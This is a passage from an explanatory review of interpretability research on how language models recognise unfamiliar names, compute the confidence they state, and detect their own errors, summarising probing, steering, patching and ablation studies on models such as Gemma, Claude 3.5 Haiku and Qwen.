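To find out whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of the smaller model as it processed 100 questions about unknown entities in each category. Adding the unknown-name direction made the model decline nearly every question, and could also make it decline to say where LeBron James was born. Adding the known-name direction made it decline slightly less often and, in one example, invent a birth date for Wilson Brown, a made-up baseball player.

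These pushes were enormous. The added direction was about twice as long as the activation itself, whereas Kumaran and colleagues never went above 15% of its length. A push of that size could produce refusals by a route the model never normally uses. A second experiment is less open to this objection. It removed the unknown-name direction d, scaled to length 1, from every weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

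W′ = W − (W d) dᵀ

After this edit no component could write along d, and refusals dropped sharply. The model therefore seems to need this direction for many of its ordinary refusals. The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, before any chat training, so chat training appears to have connected refusal to a distinction the model already made.

The features also influence retrieval. Certain attention heads in later layers move facts about a name to the last token of the prompt, where the model begins its answer. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced their attention even to a known name, and adding the known-name direction increased it. When the model registers a name as unfamiliar, it is therefore less likely to retrieve facts about that name, as well as more likely to refuse.

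The link to explicit self-report was weaker. When asked "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Steering with the known-name direction slightly strengthened this tendency for unknown names, and steering with the unknown-name direction slightly weakened it for known names.

### A refusal that recognition switches off

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model released in 2024, recognition works mainly by suppressing a refusal that is on by default. Researchers at Anthropic found this with attribution graphs, which map the features active on a single prompt and estimate how much each one contributes to the others and to the output.

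A language model guessed pickleball when given only the start of a sentence about which sport Michael Batkin plays. When asked in a chat, it apologised and said that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure by that name. In an attribution graph, the apology traces back to a group of "can't answer" features. The chat format activates these features, so they start out active for any question from a user. They are strengthened by features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

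When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate a group of "known answer" features. These suppress both the "can't answer" features and the ones for unfamiliar names, and the model answers "basketball". A simplified version of the circuit is

refusal = default + unfamiliar name − recognition

where the model refuses if the total is above zero. With made-up values of 2 for the default and 1 for an unfamiliar name, Batkin has a recognition of 0 and a total of 3, so the model refuses. Jordan might have a recognition of 5, which brings the total to −2, and the model answers.

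Such a circuit can fail because the model may recognise a person without knowing the fact in question. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it said that it could not confidently name one. Several of the "known answer" features were active on the Karpathy question, although more weakly than for Jordan. In the simplified version, a recognition of 3.5 would give −0.5, just enough to cancel the refusal without supplying a paper. Once the refusal is off, the model produces its most plausible continuation.

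Interventions support this explanation. Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Suppressing them on the Karpathy question eventually made it decline to answer, and suppressing them on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features alone did not make the model refuse to answer about Jordan, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The evidence also comes from a handful of prompts. The circuit explains these cases well, but it probably doesn't fully explain refusal in general.

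### Predicted success on reasoning problems

Recognising a name does little to help a model judge whether it can solve a logic puzzle. In *Confidence is Not Competence*, Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) looked for signals in Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B that predict success on problems requiring several steps of reasoning.

One study began with 3,000 maths problems, labelled by whether the model had solved them, and removed differences between the solved and unsolved problems that a probe could exploit. The researchers deleted problems with formats such as "true or false", balanced the topics, and matched the two groups for length, which left 423 problems in each. Probes on the last token of the prompt then predicted success with 70–75% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. On one set of activations, a linear probe scored 54% after a tenth of the prompt, 65% halfway through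 and 74% at the end. More flexible probes did no better, so a single direction captured about as much of the information as they could extract.

On hard maths problems that the model tended to fail, steering along the linear probe's direction at the last token of the prompt raised the probe's predicted chance of success from 4% to 97%, but accuracy stayed at 8.4%. The same happened with logic puzzles, programming and planning. Steering in the other direction on hard maths problems that the model could usually solve lowered the prediction from 94% to 5% and left accuracy at about 91%.

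Sanyal and colleagues conclude that the model's belief about its own chances has no influence on its performance. The experiment can't establish this, because the check that the steering had worked used the same probe that supplied the direction. If the probe's weights are w and the steering adds αw to the activation h, the probe's score becomes

w · (h + αw) + b = (w · h + b) + α|w|²

The score rises by α|w|² whatever the activation is, and whether or not any later layer reads from that direction. Going from 4% to 97% requires raising the score from about −3.2 to 3.5, which a large enough α will always do. As with the birth-year probes in Llama 2, the direction that predicts best may not be one the model uses.

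Even if the steering did change the model's own estimate of whether it will succeed, accuracy is a poor measure of the effect, because expecting to succeed does not supply missing knowledge. A prediction of success would more plausibly affect whether the model attempts a problem, how long it works on it, or how confident it says it is. A change in any of these would count as control in Nelson and Narens's sense, even if accuracy stayed the same.

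Their explanation for the result is geometric. They measured how many directions the activations vary along, using the participation ratio

PR = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

where λ_i is the variance along direction i. If the variance is spread evenly over ten directions, PR is 10. It was 34–44 at the end of the prompt and 16–18 during the written reasoning. On their view, a push along one line in the larger space is too small to redirect a process confined to the smaller one. That is possible, but nothing in the dimensions alone requires it. Ferrando and colleagues changed a model's refusals by adding a single direction before the answer, admittedly with very strong steering.

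### Knowledge of the answer or familiarity with the name

In the prompt "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", the activation on the title can't depend on the word "directed", because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A known-name feature on the title can therefore carry information about whether the model tends to know things about the film, but not about whether it knows the director in particular.

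*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026), a study of four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, shows that familiarity and knowledge can differ widely. Brzezinka asked the models who or what each of 504 athletes, cities, writers and musicians was. A third were famous, a third real but obscure, and a third invented. Linear probes separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model. Two measures of how concentrated a layer's activity is, which need no labels, reached 0.95 or more. Famous and obscure real names were almost as easy to separate, at 0.96 or more, so strange spellings do not explain the signal.

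The smallest model recognised famous athletes almost perfectly but could describe hardly any of them without adding something false. Brzezinka had each model generate five answers about each of 42 famous athletes, and another model graded them. From the smallest model to the largest, all five answers were fully correct for 0, 2, 10 and 19 athletes. These counts are low partly because the grader was strict and also failed answers cut off for length, but a more lenient grader still gave 6, 16, 24 and 33.

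For the famous athletes, predicting whether an answer would be right was much harder. The best probe reached 0.93 in the largest model, but results varied between models, and one probe did worse than the threshold that Brzezinka set using shuffled labels. Measuring how much five sampled answers differed in meaning gave an AUROC of up to 0.87 on this task, while the concentration measures were of little use. The same method was worse at recognising names, with an AUROC of 0.71–0.83.

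A model can also have a familiarity signal and show almost no caution. Brzezinka counted two refusals and one hedged answer among 2,520 sampled answers about athletes, two thirds of which concerned obscure or invented athletes. By the definition used here, the signal in these models has not been shown to be a metacognitive state, because it hardly ever led them to refuse or hedge.

Even when a model acts on familiarity, the signal does not detect errors in what the model has learned. The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* reports that the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when the prompt is in Arabic, and that steering its entity features works on that false belief too. Acting on familiarity has another drawback. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that a system that abstains when a name seems unfamiliar abstains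 more often on obscure people and places, and that steering can suppress abstention as easily as induce it.

Signals at the end of the question are better candidates for an assessment of knowledge, because they can reflect the fact requested and whatever the model has retrieved by then. Ferrando and colleagues found one in an earlier Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. They compared activations on the tokens just before the answer, using questions the model had tried to answer, and one feature separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was most active in passages about unknown or undisclosed things, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. The feature predicts errors, but they did not steer it, so its influence on the model remains unknown. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal signals of this sort mostly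 reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, not whether what it says is true.

A similar problem arises when people feel they know an answer they can't yet recall. One theory traces this feeling to the familiarity of the question. The psychologist Asher Koriat argued in the 1990s that it comes instead from the search for the answer. People can't inspect their memory to see whether the answer is there, so they go by how much comes to mind, such as a first letter or a related fact. Both right and wrong fragments strengthen the feeling, which is usually accurate only because most of what comes to mind is right.

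Koriat later combined the two theories. Familiarity affects the feeling of knowing early on, and when it is high enough to prompt a search, the results of the search matter too. The findings in Gemma 2 are similar, since features for unfamiliar names reduce the attention that would retrieve facts about them. But Koriat could vary how familiar a question was separately from how much came to mind. Claude's error in crediting the paper to Karpathy shows why the same experiment is needed in models, comparing equally familiar names where the model knows the relevant facts in one case and lacks them in the other.

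## How a model computes the confidence it states

After a model answers a question, a user can ask how sure it is, and the model might reply "85%" or "highly likely". Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how the company's Gemma 3 27B model arrives at such ratings and presented the results at ICML 2026.

Researchers have compared two hypotheses about how a model computes the confidence it states. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the model computes its confidence only when someone asks for it, by going back over the question and the answer. Under the cached-retrieval hypothesis, the model assesses its answer while producing it, whether or not anyone will ask for its confidence, and stores the result until it is needed.

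### A token that cannot see the request

Gemma first answered trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The researchers then put each question and answer into a new prompt, which began by telling the model that it would see a question and its own earlier answer. After the answer came a line break, then instructions to choose one of ten classes, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%), without any reasoning. The prompt ended with "Confidence:", and the model's next words were its rating.

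Each class began with a different token, so the first token after the colon identified the rating. To average the ratings, the researchers used the midpoint of each class, such as 0.85 for "Highly likely". On 7,858 questions, Gemma answered 77.4% correctly, and its ratings had an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.12.

The post-answer token is the line break directly after the answer. Its activation would be the same if the prompt went on to ask for a poem instead of a rating, so the request for a rating can't have caused a confidence signal there. The final colon can attend to the whole prompt, including the request.

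Both hypotheses predict that changing the activation at the final colon will change the rating. Only cached retrieval predicts that changing the activation at the post-answer token will raise or lower the rating. It also predicts that changes at the post-answer token will work at earlier layers than changes at the colon, since the model has to store the assessment before it can retrieve it at the colon.

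### Interventions at the post-answer token

The researchers steered the model on 200 questions, half with ratings from the top three classes and half from the bottom three. The average rating without steering was 0.55. Adding the high-confidence direction at the post-answer token raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them, with the strongest effects at layers 21–25 of 62. At the final colon, steering worked best at layers 30–35. Steering had no effect at the token after the post-answer token, at an earlier colon in the instructions, or at the first token of the answer. It worked at the last token of the answer, but this result is harder to interpret because that token is also part of the answer's content.

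A direction built from confident and unconfident trials could simply reflect cautious wording such as "maybe". Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o mini check the answers for such words, and it found none.

Patching tests more directly whether the token normally carries the information. For 200 questions with high ratings, the researchers replaced the answer's embeddings (the lists of numbers the network starts from) with averages. Gemma's confidence then fell to the lowest class, and the first token of its rating changed on every question. Restoring the original activation at the post-answer token alone brought back about a quarter of the lost confidence at layer 25. Restoring the final colon brought back nearly all of it after layer 30, as expected, because the network computes the rating directly from the colon's residual stream.

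The patching experiment used only high-confidence questions, so it leaves a simpler explanation open. The restored activation might indicate only that a sensible answer had been there, which would raise the rating from "No chance" regardless of the model's confidence in that answer.

In the swap experiment, the researchers moved post-answer activations between trials. An activation from a low-confidence trial lowered the rating of a high-confidence trial, and an activation from a high-confidence trial raised the rating of a low-confidence one. Both shifts were larger than the changes caused by swaps between trials with similar ratings. The effect was strongest at layer 26. Each condition had 400 recipient trials, but Gemma gave so few low ratings that the researchers drew the low-confidence recipients repeatedly from a pool of 221.

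Ablating the post-answer token by replacing its activations with their average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials partly disrupted the ratings, most strongly at layer 25. Ablating the final colon also partly disrupted them, after layer 30. Ablating the token next to the post-answer token had no effect.

### The route from answer to rating

If the model stores its assessment at the post-answer token, the final colon should have to read it from there. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by blocking attention between tokens and counting how often the first token of the rating changed. With the original prompt, they obtained these results:

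| Attention blocked | Ratings changed |
|---|---|
| Final colon to the question and answer | about 10% |
| Final colon to the token after the post-answer token (control) | about 10% |
| Final colon to the post-answer token | no effect |
| All later tokens to the post-answer token | 20% |
| All later tokens to the last answer token | 50% |
| The same, but the post-answer token can still read it | 20% |
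| All later tokens to the whole answer | 70% |
| The same, but the post-answer token can still read it | 40% |

The final colon evidently doesn't need to attend to the question or the answer, which counts against the simplest just-in-time account. But blocking its attention to the post-answer token also had no effect, and cached retrieval seems to require that connection. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the information passed indirectly through the long instructions, whose tokens could attend to the post-answer token and pass on the stored signal. Consistent with this, blocking every later token from attending to the post-answer token did change the ratings.

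To remove the detour, they wrote a minimal prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9 almost immediately after the answer. They blocked attention across twelve consecutive layers at a time, on 500 questions. Blocking attention from the colon to the post-answer token now changed about 21% of the ratings, peaking at layers 30–36, compared with about 10% for the control. Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer still had no more effect than the control. Blocking attention from the post-answer token to the answer changed about 20% of the ratings, at layers 22–28. The information therefore appears to move from the answer to the post-answer token in the middle layers, and then to the colon six to eight layers later.

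The results are weaker evidence against just-in-time computation in general, because blocking the final colon rules out only an assessment of the answer at the colon itself. The instruction tokens come after the request has begun, and they can attend to the answer too. In the long prompt, the model could assess the answer on request at some of these tokens and pass the result to the colon.

The table suggests that something like this may happen. Hiding the whole answer changed 70% of the ratings. When only the post-answer token could read the answer, 40% still changed, so other tokens were reading something in the answer that affected the rating. Hiding the answer's last token changed 50% of the ratings, and letting the post-answer token read it reduced that to 20%. These percentages aren't strictly additive, because a rating either changes or doesn't. Still, they don't fit well with Kumaran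 and colleagues' view that cached retrieval is the dominant but not the only pathway.

However, the interventions may understate the importance of the stored signal. Patching restored one token at one layer, while the damaged answer kept feeding into every other token and into the layers above. After ablation at one layer, the post-answer token can still collect the information again at the next. The recovery of about a quarter could therefore reflect one pathway that carries more than a quarter of the information, or several overlapping pathways, and single-token experiments can't distinguish the two.

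Another part of the network affects stated confidence at the final token. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that inflate confidence in two small models, Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. They had each model answer a question and then rate its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, they made a second version of the prompt with the right answer in its place. They focused on cases in which the model was confident in its wrong answer and much less confident in the right one.

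Zhao and colleagues measured a model's preference for high confidence by subtracting the average score of low ratings, such as 10 and 20, from that of high ones, such as 80 and 90. Cutting 3,000 of the model's more than half a million connections removed 74–79% of this preference. The important components were mostly MLPs in the middle and late layers, along with a few attention heads. Zhao and colleagues ablated individual components only at the last token of the prompt, so their results fit a late stage that turns a stored signal into an inflated rating and a model that stores nothing equally well.

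Steering those components reduced ECE in Qwen from 0.492 to 0.111 on one set of trivia questions. But lowering every rating would have a similar effect in a model that is usually wrong and nearly always confident.

### How far the result generalises

Kumaran and colleagues repeated their main experiments with a 0–100 rating scale, with mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions in Gemma, and with Qwen 2.5 7B. In each case, the post-answer token affected the rating and the token next to it did not. Steering was weaker in Qwen. On the multiple-choice questions, where Gemma gave mostly high ratings, the swaps were mainly effective at raising low ratings.

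The same asymmetry appeared in Magistral Small, which writes out its reasoning and rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain". Patching at the post-answer token worked in this model even after the researchers had damaged the question, the reasoning and the answer together. But ablation in the same model showed that the rating doesn't depend on that token alone.

None of these experiments varied the wording of the request within a rating format. Kumaran and colleagues did not test instructions to respond confidently or cautiously, which might change the stored signal or only how the model converts it into a rating. They also did not identify the attention heads that carry the signal to the colon.

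### Stated confidence and output probability

A transformer cannot read its stated confidence directly from its output probabilities, because it computes them after the last layer and never feeds them back. Later tokens receive only the chosen word and the activations that earlier tokens had at the layer below. The post-answer token collects its information around layer 25, so it cannot use the answer tokens' activations from layer 62. A first-order account, which treats stated confidence as a readout of the output probability, must therefore mean that the rating draws on the same evidence that later layers use to produce that probability.

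If so, the two measures should agree closely. Kumaran and colleagues summarised the log probabilities of each answer's tokens in six ways: the average, minimum, maximum, variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. A regression on all six summaries explained 10% of the variation in ratings on held-out questions. Gemma's ratings also varied between prompts, so no measure could be expected to explain all of their variation, but ratings from an earlier run with a different prompt explained 40%.

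The researchers then added the post-answer activation to the regression and calculated

unique share = R²(activation and probabilities) − R²(probabilities alone)

where R² is the share of variation explained. At layer 40, the unique share was 38%, which means that the activation and the probabilities together explained about 48%. The exact figure depends on the regression. In another analysis, with a different penalty on large weights, the post-answer activation alone explained about 75%. Either way, the activation contains much more information about the rating than the output probabilities do.

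A second comparison uses the last token before the answer, whose residual stream produces the answer's first word. If the model based its rating on the evidence it used to choose its words, interventions at this token should change the rating. Steering, patching and ablation there had no effect, and a probe at the same token explained only about 20% of the variation in ratings. This test is incomplete for answers of several tokens, because the evidence for the later words lies within the answer.

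Kumaran and colleagues take these results as support for a second-order account. Their data do show that stated confidence contains information beyond the output probabilities, but that information didn't make the ratings more accurate. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 on these questions, compared with 0.75 for the average output probability. If the post-answer token holds a better assessment of the answer, the rating doesn't reflect it.

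Later work by the study's lead author suggests what the extra information might be. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) had models answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence, then decide in a separate prompt whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". The experiment used four models that don't write out their reasoning: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B.

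Output probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62–0.80, compared with 0.53–0.65 for ratings in words. But in every combination of model and question set, the ratings in words predicted the later decision better than they predicted correctness. Output probability predicted both about equally well.

This difference could arise even if a rating were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer it rates below 50%, for example, the rating predicts the decision perfectly, even if it predicts correctness poorly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that output probability could predict and examined the remainder. Across the eight combinations, the remainder predicted correctness with a median AUROC of 0.49 (chance is 0.5) and the decision with a median of 0.64. In these tests, stated confidence added information beyond output probability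 about whether the model would stand by its answer, but not about whether the answer was right.

The activations showed a similar pattern. At the post-answer token in Gemma 4, a probe at layer 38 predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, before the model had seen the prompt that asked for it. The best probes for correctness reached about 0.66. The directions of the decision and correctness probes were almost perpendicular (cosine −0.01). At the last token of the question, before the answer, the decision probe reached only 0.68, so most of the signal emerged with the answer. Results for Gemma 3 27B were broadly similar.

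Some of this gap is expected because a model's decision depends only on the model and the prompt, while correctness also depends on facts the model may never have learned. Even a signal that is the model's best estimate of being right could therefore predict its behaviour better than it predicts correctness. The analysis of the remainder is stronger evidence, but it assumes that output probability captures nearly all the information the model has about correctness. This is reasonable for multiple-choice questions, where the probabilities of the option letters are easy to compare.

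Output probability is a less reasonable measure of confidence for models that reason before answering. In four such models, stated confidence again predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 tests. Yet it also separated right from wrong answers better than output probability did in four of the seven tests where Kumaran could compare them. Once a model has written out its reasoning, the final answer is often a nearly certain continuation of the text, so its probability indicates little about earlier doubts.

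### Neurons that spread out the output probabilities

The output probability has a confidence mechanism of its own, which works quite differently from the stored signal. It involves entropy neurons, a small group of neurons in a transformer's last MLP. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

H = −Σ_i p_i · log p_i

The entropy of a model's next-token distribution is zero when the model puts all the probability on one token and highest when every token is equally likely. Earlier researchers had found neurons with unusually large weights that seemed to have hardly any effect on the scores of individual tokens. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explained how these neurons work.

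Just before the unembedding, a normalisation step divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. A neuron can therefore change every score by making the residual stream larger, even if it writes in a direction that has no direct effect on the scores.

Suppose the residual stream is a vector of three numbers. The unembedding uses the first as the score for "Paris" and the second as the score for "Lyon", and ignores the third. Before the unembedding, a simplified normalisation divides each number by the vector's length and multiplies it by 10. The vector (4, 3, 0) has length 5, so the scores are 8 and 6, and the softmax gives "Paris" a probability of 88%. Now a neuron adds 12 to the third number. The vector (4, 3, 12) has length 13, so the scores shrink to about 3.1 and 2.3. "Paris" still ranks first, but its probability falls to 68%.

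The residual stream of OpenAI's GPT-2 Small has 768 numbers, and Stolfo and colleagues found about a dozen directions in it that the unembedding almost ignores. The entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions. To test the mechanism, the researchers ablated neurons twice, once normally and once with the divisor held at its original value. For 100 random neurons, both ablations had about the same effect on the model's predictions. For six entropy neurons, holding the divisor fixed removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it, whereas in the toy example it would remove all of it. They also found entropy neurons in several other models, including Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B.

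One neuron in GPT-2 Small seems to hedge the model's predictions. It makes them slightly worse when the model is right, but prevents large penalties when the model is confidently wrong. The neuron is especially active when a passage repeats, because the model can then predict the next word with high confidence by copying it from the earlier occurrence. When Stolfo and colleagues kept the neuron at its pre-repetition average while the passage repeated, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. Ablating attention heads that detect repetition also reduced the neuron's activity, so the neuron responds to the model's own detection of repeated text.

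Later studies have qualified this account. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), which examines these neurons when a prompt contradicts what a model has learned, found that they have smaller weights than other neurons in Llama 3 8B, whereas in GPT-2 they have larger ones. Large weights are therefore an unreliable way to find them. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) confirmed that ablating three of them in GPT-2 Medium changes entropy far more than prediction error. But versions of the model without normalisation, in which the neurons can't work this way, were overconfident, and the loss of this mechanism did not fully explain why.

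Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained further to follow instructions. The instruction-trained versions tend to be more overconfident, but their entropy neurons were largely the same as the base models', so these neurons don't explain the difference in confidence.

Entropy neurons can't supply the signal at the post-answer token either. They sit in the last MLP, so their output at one token goes to the unembedding without passing through another attention layer and can't affect later tokens. They could act at the final colon, where the model chooses a rating, but they would only make the probabilities of the ten classes more even. The most probable class would stay the same, and so would the stated rating under greedy decoding.

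### Self-assessment without a request

Steyvers and Peters suggested that models may differ from people by evaluating their own answers only when asked. People's confidence judgements are usually thought to involve a separate evaluation of the representations behind a choice.

The experiments at the post-answer token are the best evidence against this suggestion. In Gemma 3 27B, at least, a signal that influences the rating is present at that token before the request for a rating appears, and swapping the signal between questions moves the rating in the expected direction.

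The experiments show that the model assesses an answer when it reads it back, but it is less certain that it does so in ordinary use. The prompt opened by presenting an answer as one the model had given before, which may itself suggest a review. Kumaran and colleagues argue that the activation at the post-answer token is exactly what it would be if the model had just written the answer. That would be true only if all the preceding text were identical, but the answers came from an earlier run in which the prompt began with the confidence instructions. A more direct test would record the post-answer activation while the model answers a plain question, then use that activation in the swap experiment.

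It is also unclear how much the assessment depends on the answer being the model's own. Wrong answers in text are often followed by corrections, so a network can predict text better if it represents whether an answer fits its question, whoever wrote it. Such a signal could still count as second-order in the sense of Fleming and Daw, in whose model evaluating one's own choice is much like evaluating someone else's.

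Models state higher confidence in an answer when it is presented as their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated their confidence in each of the four options of a multiple-choice question, and the ratings should have added up to 100%. They added up to roughly 135–243% when each option was presented as the user's answer, and 198–315% when it was presented as the model's own. Nobody has yet tested whether this bias is already present at the post-answer token or arises later, when the model produces the rating.

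Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, provide weaker evidence of unprompted self-assessment than they seem to. Their prompts asked models to answer questions and did not mention confidence. A linear probe on Qwen 2.5 7B predicted how often the model would be right over 50 attempts at a question, with a correlation of 0.80. But the probe used activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written an answer that a second-order evaluation could assess. It therefore picked up an expectation of success, like the signals that Kadavath and colleagues and others found before the answer.

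Miao and Ungar also trained a probe to predict stated confidence. Its weights were nearly perpendicular to those of the accuracy probe, with a cosine below 0.04, and they infer that the model has information about its accuracy that it fails to express. This is weak evidence, because two probes can have very different weights and still give similar predictions when the activation's components are correlated. They also computed the two directions from differences between average activations. When the model only rated its confidence, these directions were moderately aligned in one layer, with a cosine of 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response, they were largely opposed, with a cosine as low as −0.63.

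The way a prompt combines answering and rating can therefore change how closely confidence follows accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues put the two steps in separate prompts, so their results may not apply to ordinary chats. In their setting, there is good evidence that the post-answer token holds a signal the model uses for its rating. They also link this token to a model's ability to detect its own errors.

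## How a model detects its own errors

A model that always picks its most probable answer can't tell from its output probabilities alone that the answer is wrong. A low probability can mark the answer as doubtful, but the model needs information that those probabilities lack to judge that another answer is better.

Kumaran and colleagues compare error detection to recognition without recall. A person who can't recall an actor's name may still know at once that a friend's suggestion is wrong. Similarly, a model might recognise a wrong answer when it reads the answer back. The post-answer signal that influences Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence could reflect this recognition.

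### Answering, verifying and answering again

To test whether Gemma also uses that signal to detect its errors, Kumaran and colleagues gave it three prompts for each of 7,227 trivia questions. They first asked for a short answer, without reasoning, and a confidence rating. Then they showed Gemma the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was correct, allowing only Y or N. Finally, they showed it the question, its answer and this verdict, and asked what it believed the correct answer was. Decoding was greedy throughout, so a second answer couldn't improve on the first through random sampling.

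Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma approved 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 1.67 and a criterion of −1.34, a strong bias towards approval. It rejected only 540 of its 1,764 wrong answers, but about four in five of the answers it rejected were wrong, because it rejected so few right ones.

Gemma's revisions mostly followed its judgments of its own answers. It changed 528 of the 540 incorrect answers it had judged incorrect, but only 27% of the incorrect answers it had judged correct. About a third of the changes in each group produced a correct answer.

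Error detection may not explain the whole gain of 3.7 points. The first prompt forbade reasoning, but the second answers often contained some, and reasoning might improve a model's trivia answers even if the model detected no mistake. A fairer baseline would be a fresh answer with reasoning allowed.

The lean towards yes depends on the answer being judged. Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o write wrong answers to 1,929 of the questions and showed them to Gemma as "the candidate's answer". Gemma approved 31% of the plausible answers, 11% of the on-topic but clearly wrong ones, and 2% of the unrelated ones. It approved 59% of its own wrong answers when they had the same label. A model's own errors are especially hard for it to detect, because they are wrong answers that it found more probable than the right one.

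### What the post-answer token predicts

Kumaran and colleagues then trained probes on the post-answer activation at layer 30, recorded while Gemma read its answer in the second prompt. They compared the probes with behavioural measures, such as output probability and stated confidence. These are the AUROCs for each prediction:

| Prediction | Answers | Output probability | Stated confidence | Behavioural measures combined | Post-answer probe |
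|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, all answers | 7,223 | 0.665 | 0.800 | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| Verdict, wrong answers | 1,764 | 0.530 | 0.703 | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether a wrong answer changes | 1,764 | 0.508 | 0.657 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether a changed wrong answer becomes right | 856 | 0.518 | 0.524 | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The combined measures for the verdict on all answers include whether the answer was right, and those for the last two predictions include how strongly Gemma preferred Y to N.

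The 0.958 for wrong answers measures how well the probe separates the wrong answers that Gemma rejected from those it approved. Kumaran and colleagues also report 0.892 for the same measure, next to a plot of the scores from a probe trained on the verdict. They don't explain why the two figures differ, but they use 0.958 in their comparison with the behavioural measures. Neither figure measures how well the probe tells right answers from wrong ones, because every answer in the set is wrong.

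The probe shows that Gemma's verdict is largely settled at a token that can't attend to the instruction to verify. But these comparisons don't establish Kumaran and colleagues' conclusion that the activation contains more information about Gemma's accuracy than its stated confidence does. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict and only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. The probe also had an advantage, since it read activations from the same run that produced the verdict, while the stated confidence came from an earlier run with a different prompt.

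A less prominent result is better evidence that Gemma's verdicts reflect more than its output probabilities. The average output probability alone predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.668, and adding whether the answer was correct raised the AUROC to 0.766. Because statistical dependence is symmetric, the verdict must also carry information about correctness that the average lacks. The average is a crude summary of the probabilities, though, and a better one might narrow the gap between the two AUROCs.

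Predicting which errors Gemma can correct was much harder. Given one wrong answer that Gemma went on to correct and one that it changed without success, the probe ranked the corrected one higher 61% of the time. The combined behavioural measures did so 47.5% of the time, which is below chance and best treated as no information, so the probe's real advantage is about 11 percentage points. Across all 1,764 wrong answers, the figures were 75.1% for the probe and 72.4% for the behavioural measures. These mostly reflect how well each predicts whether Gemma changes its answer at all, since an unchanged wrong answer stays wrong.

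The advantage was also small in Qwen 2.5 7B, at 0.679 against 0.575. It was far larger when Gemma had to label whether one sentence entailed, contradicted or was neutral towards another (0.862, with the behavioural measures near chance). But that task has only three labels, so a model that abandons one has only two left to choose from. The probes for correctable errors did not transfer between this task and trivia, whereas a verdict probe trained on sentence pairs predicted verdicts on trivia with an AUROC of 0.934. Gemma's internal signal that an answer is wrong therefore seems more general than its signal of whether it can correct the error.

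### Restoring and removing the signal

Kumaran and colleagues next used 1,000 trivia questions to test whether the verdict depends on the post-answer activation. When they replaced the answer's embeddings with averages, d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09, so Gemma could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. They then restored one activation at a time from the unaltered run. Restoring the last token of the answer at layer 15 raised d′ to 1.23, and restoring the last token of the prompt at layer 35 raised it to 1.25. Restoring the post-answer token at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, which recovered 74% of the loss. Restoring the token directly after the post-answer token had no effect, although probes could read the verdict there.

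This is stronger evidence than the matching experiment on stated confidence provided. In that experiment, the restored activation might have indicated only that a sensible answer had been there. Such a signal would be much the same for right and wrong answers, so it could make Gemma say Y more often but could not restore d′.

The ablation results were different. Ablating the post-answer token alone changed d′ by at most 0.06 at any layer. Ablating the last answer token alone lowered d′ to −0.21 at layer 22 but had no effect by layer 30. In the layers between, ablating both tokens lowered d′ further, to 0.31 at layer 27, compared with 0.82 when only the last answer token was ablated.

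The two tokens therefore seem to hold overlapping information, so that either can partly replace the other. Ablating the last answer token also removes part of the answer. By layer 30, where restoring the post-answer token worked best, even ablating both tokens made little difference, presumably because the information needed for the verdict had already reached later tokens. The post-answer signal is thus sufficient to restore most of Gemma's error detection, but Gemma can also detect errors without it.

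Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern, with a 70% recovery at the post-answer token. But damaging the answer lowered its d′ only from 1.44 to 0.83. Qwen could apparently still classify many answers as right or wrong from the question alone, perhaps because hard questions tend to get wrong answers.

### Matching digits instead of checking the sum

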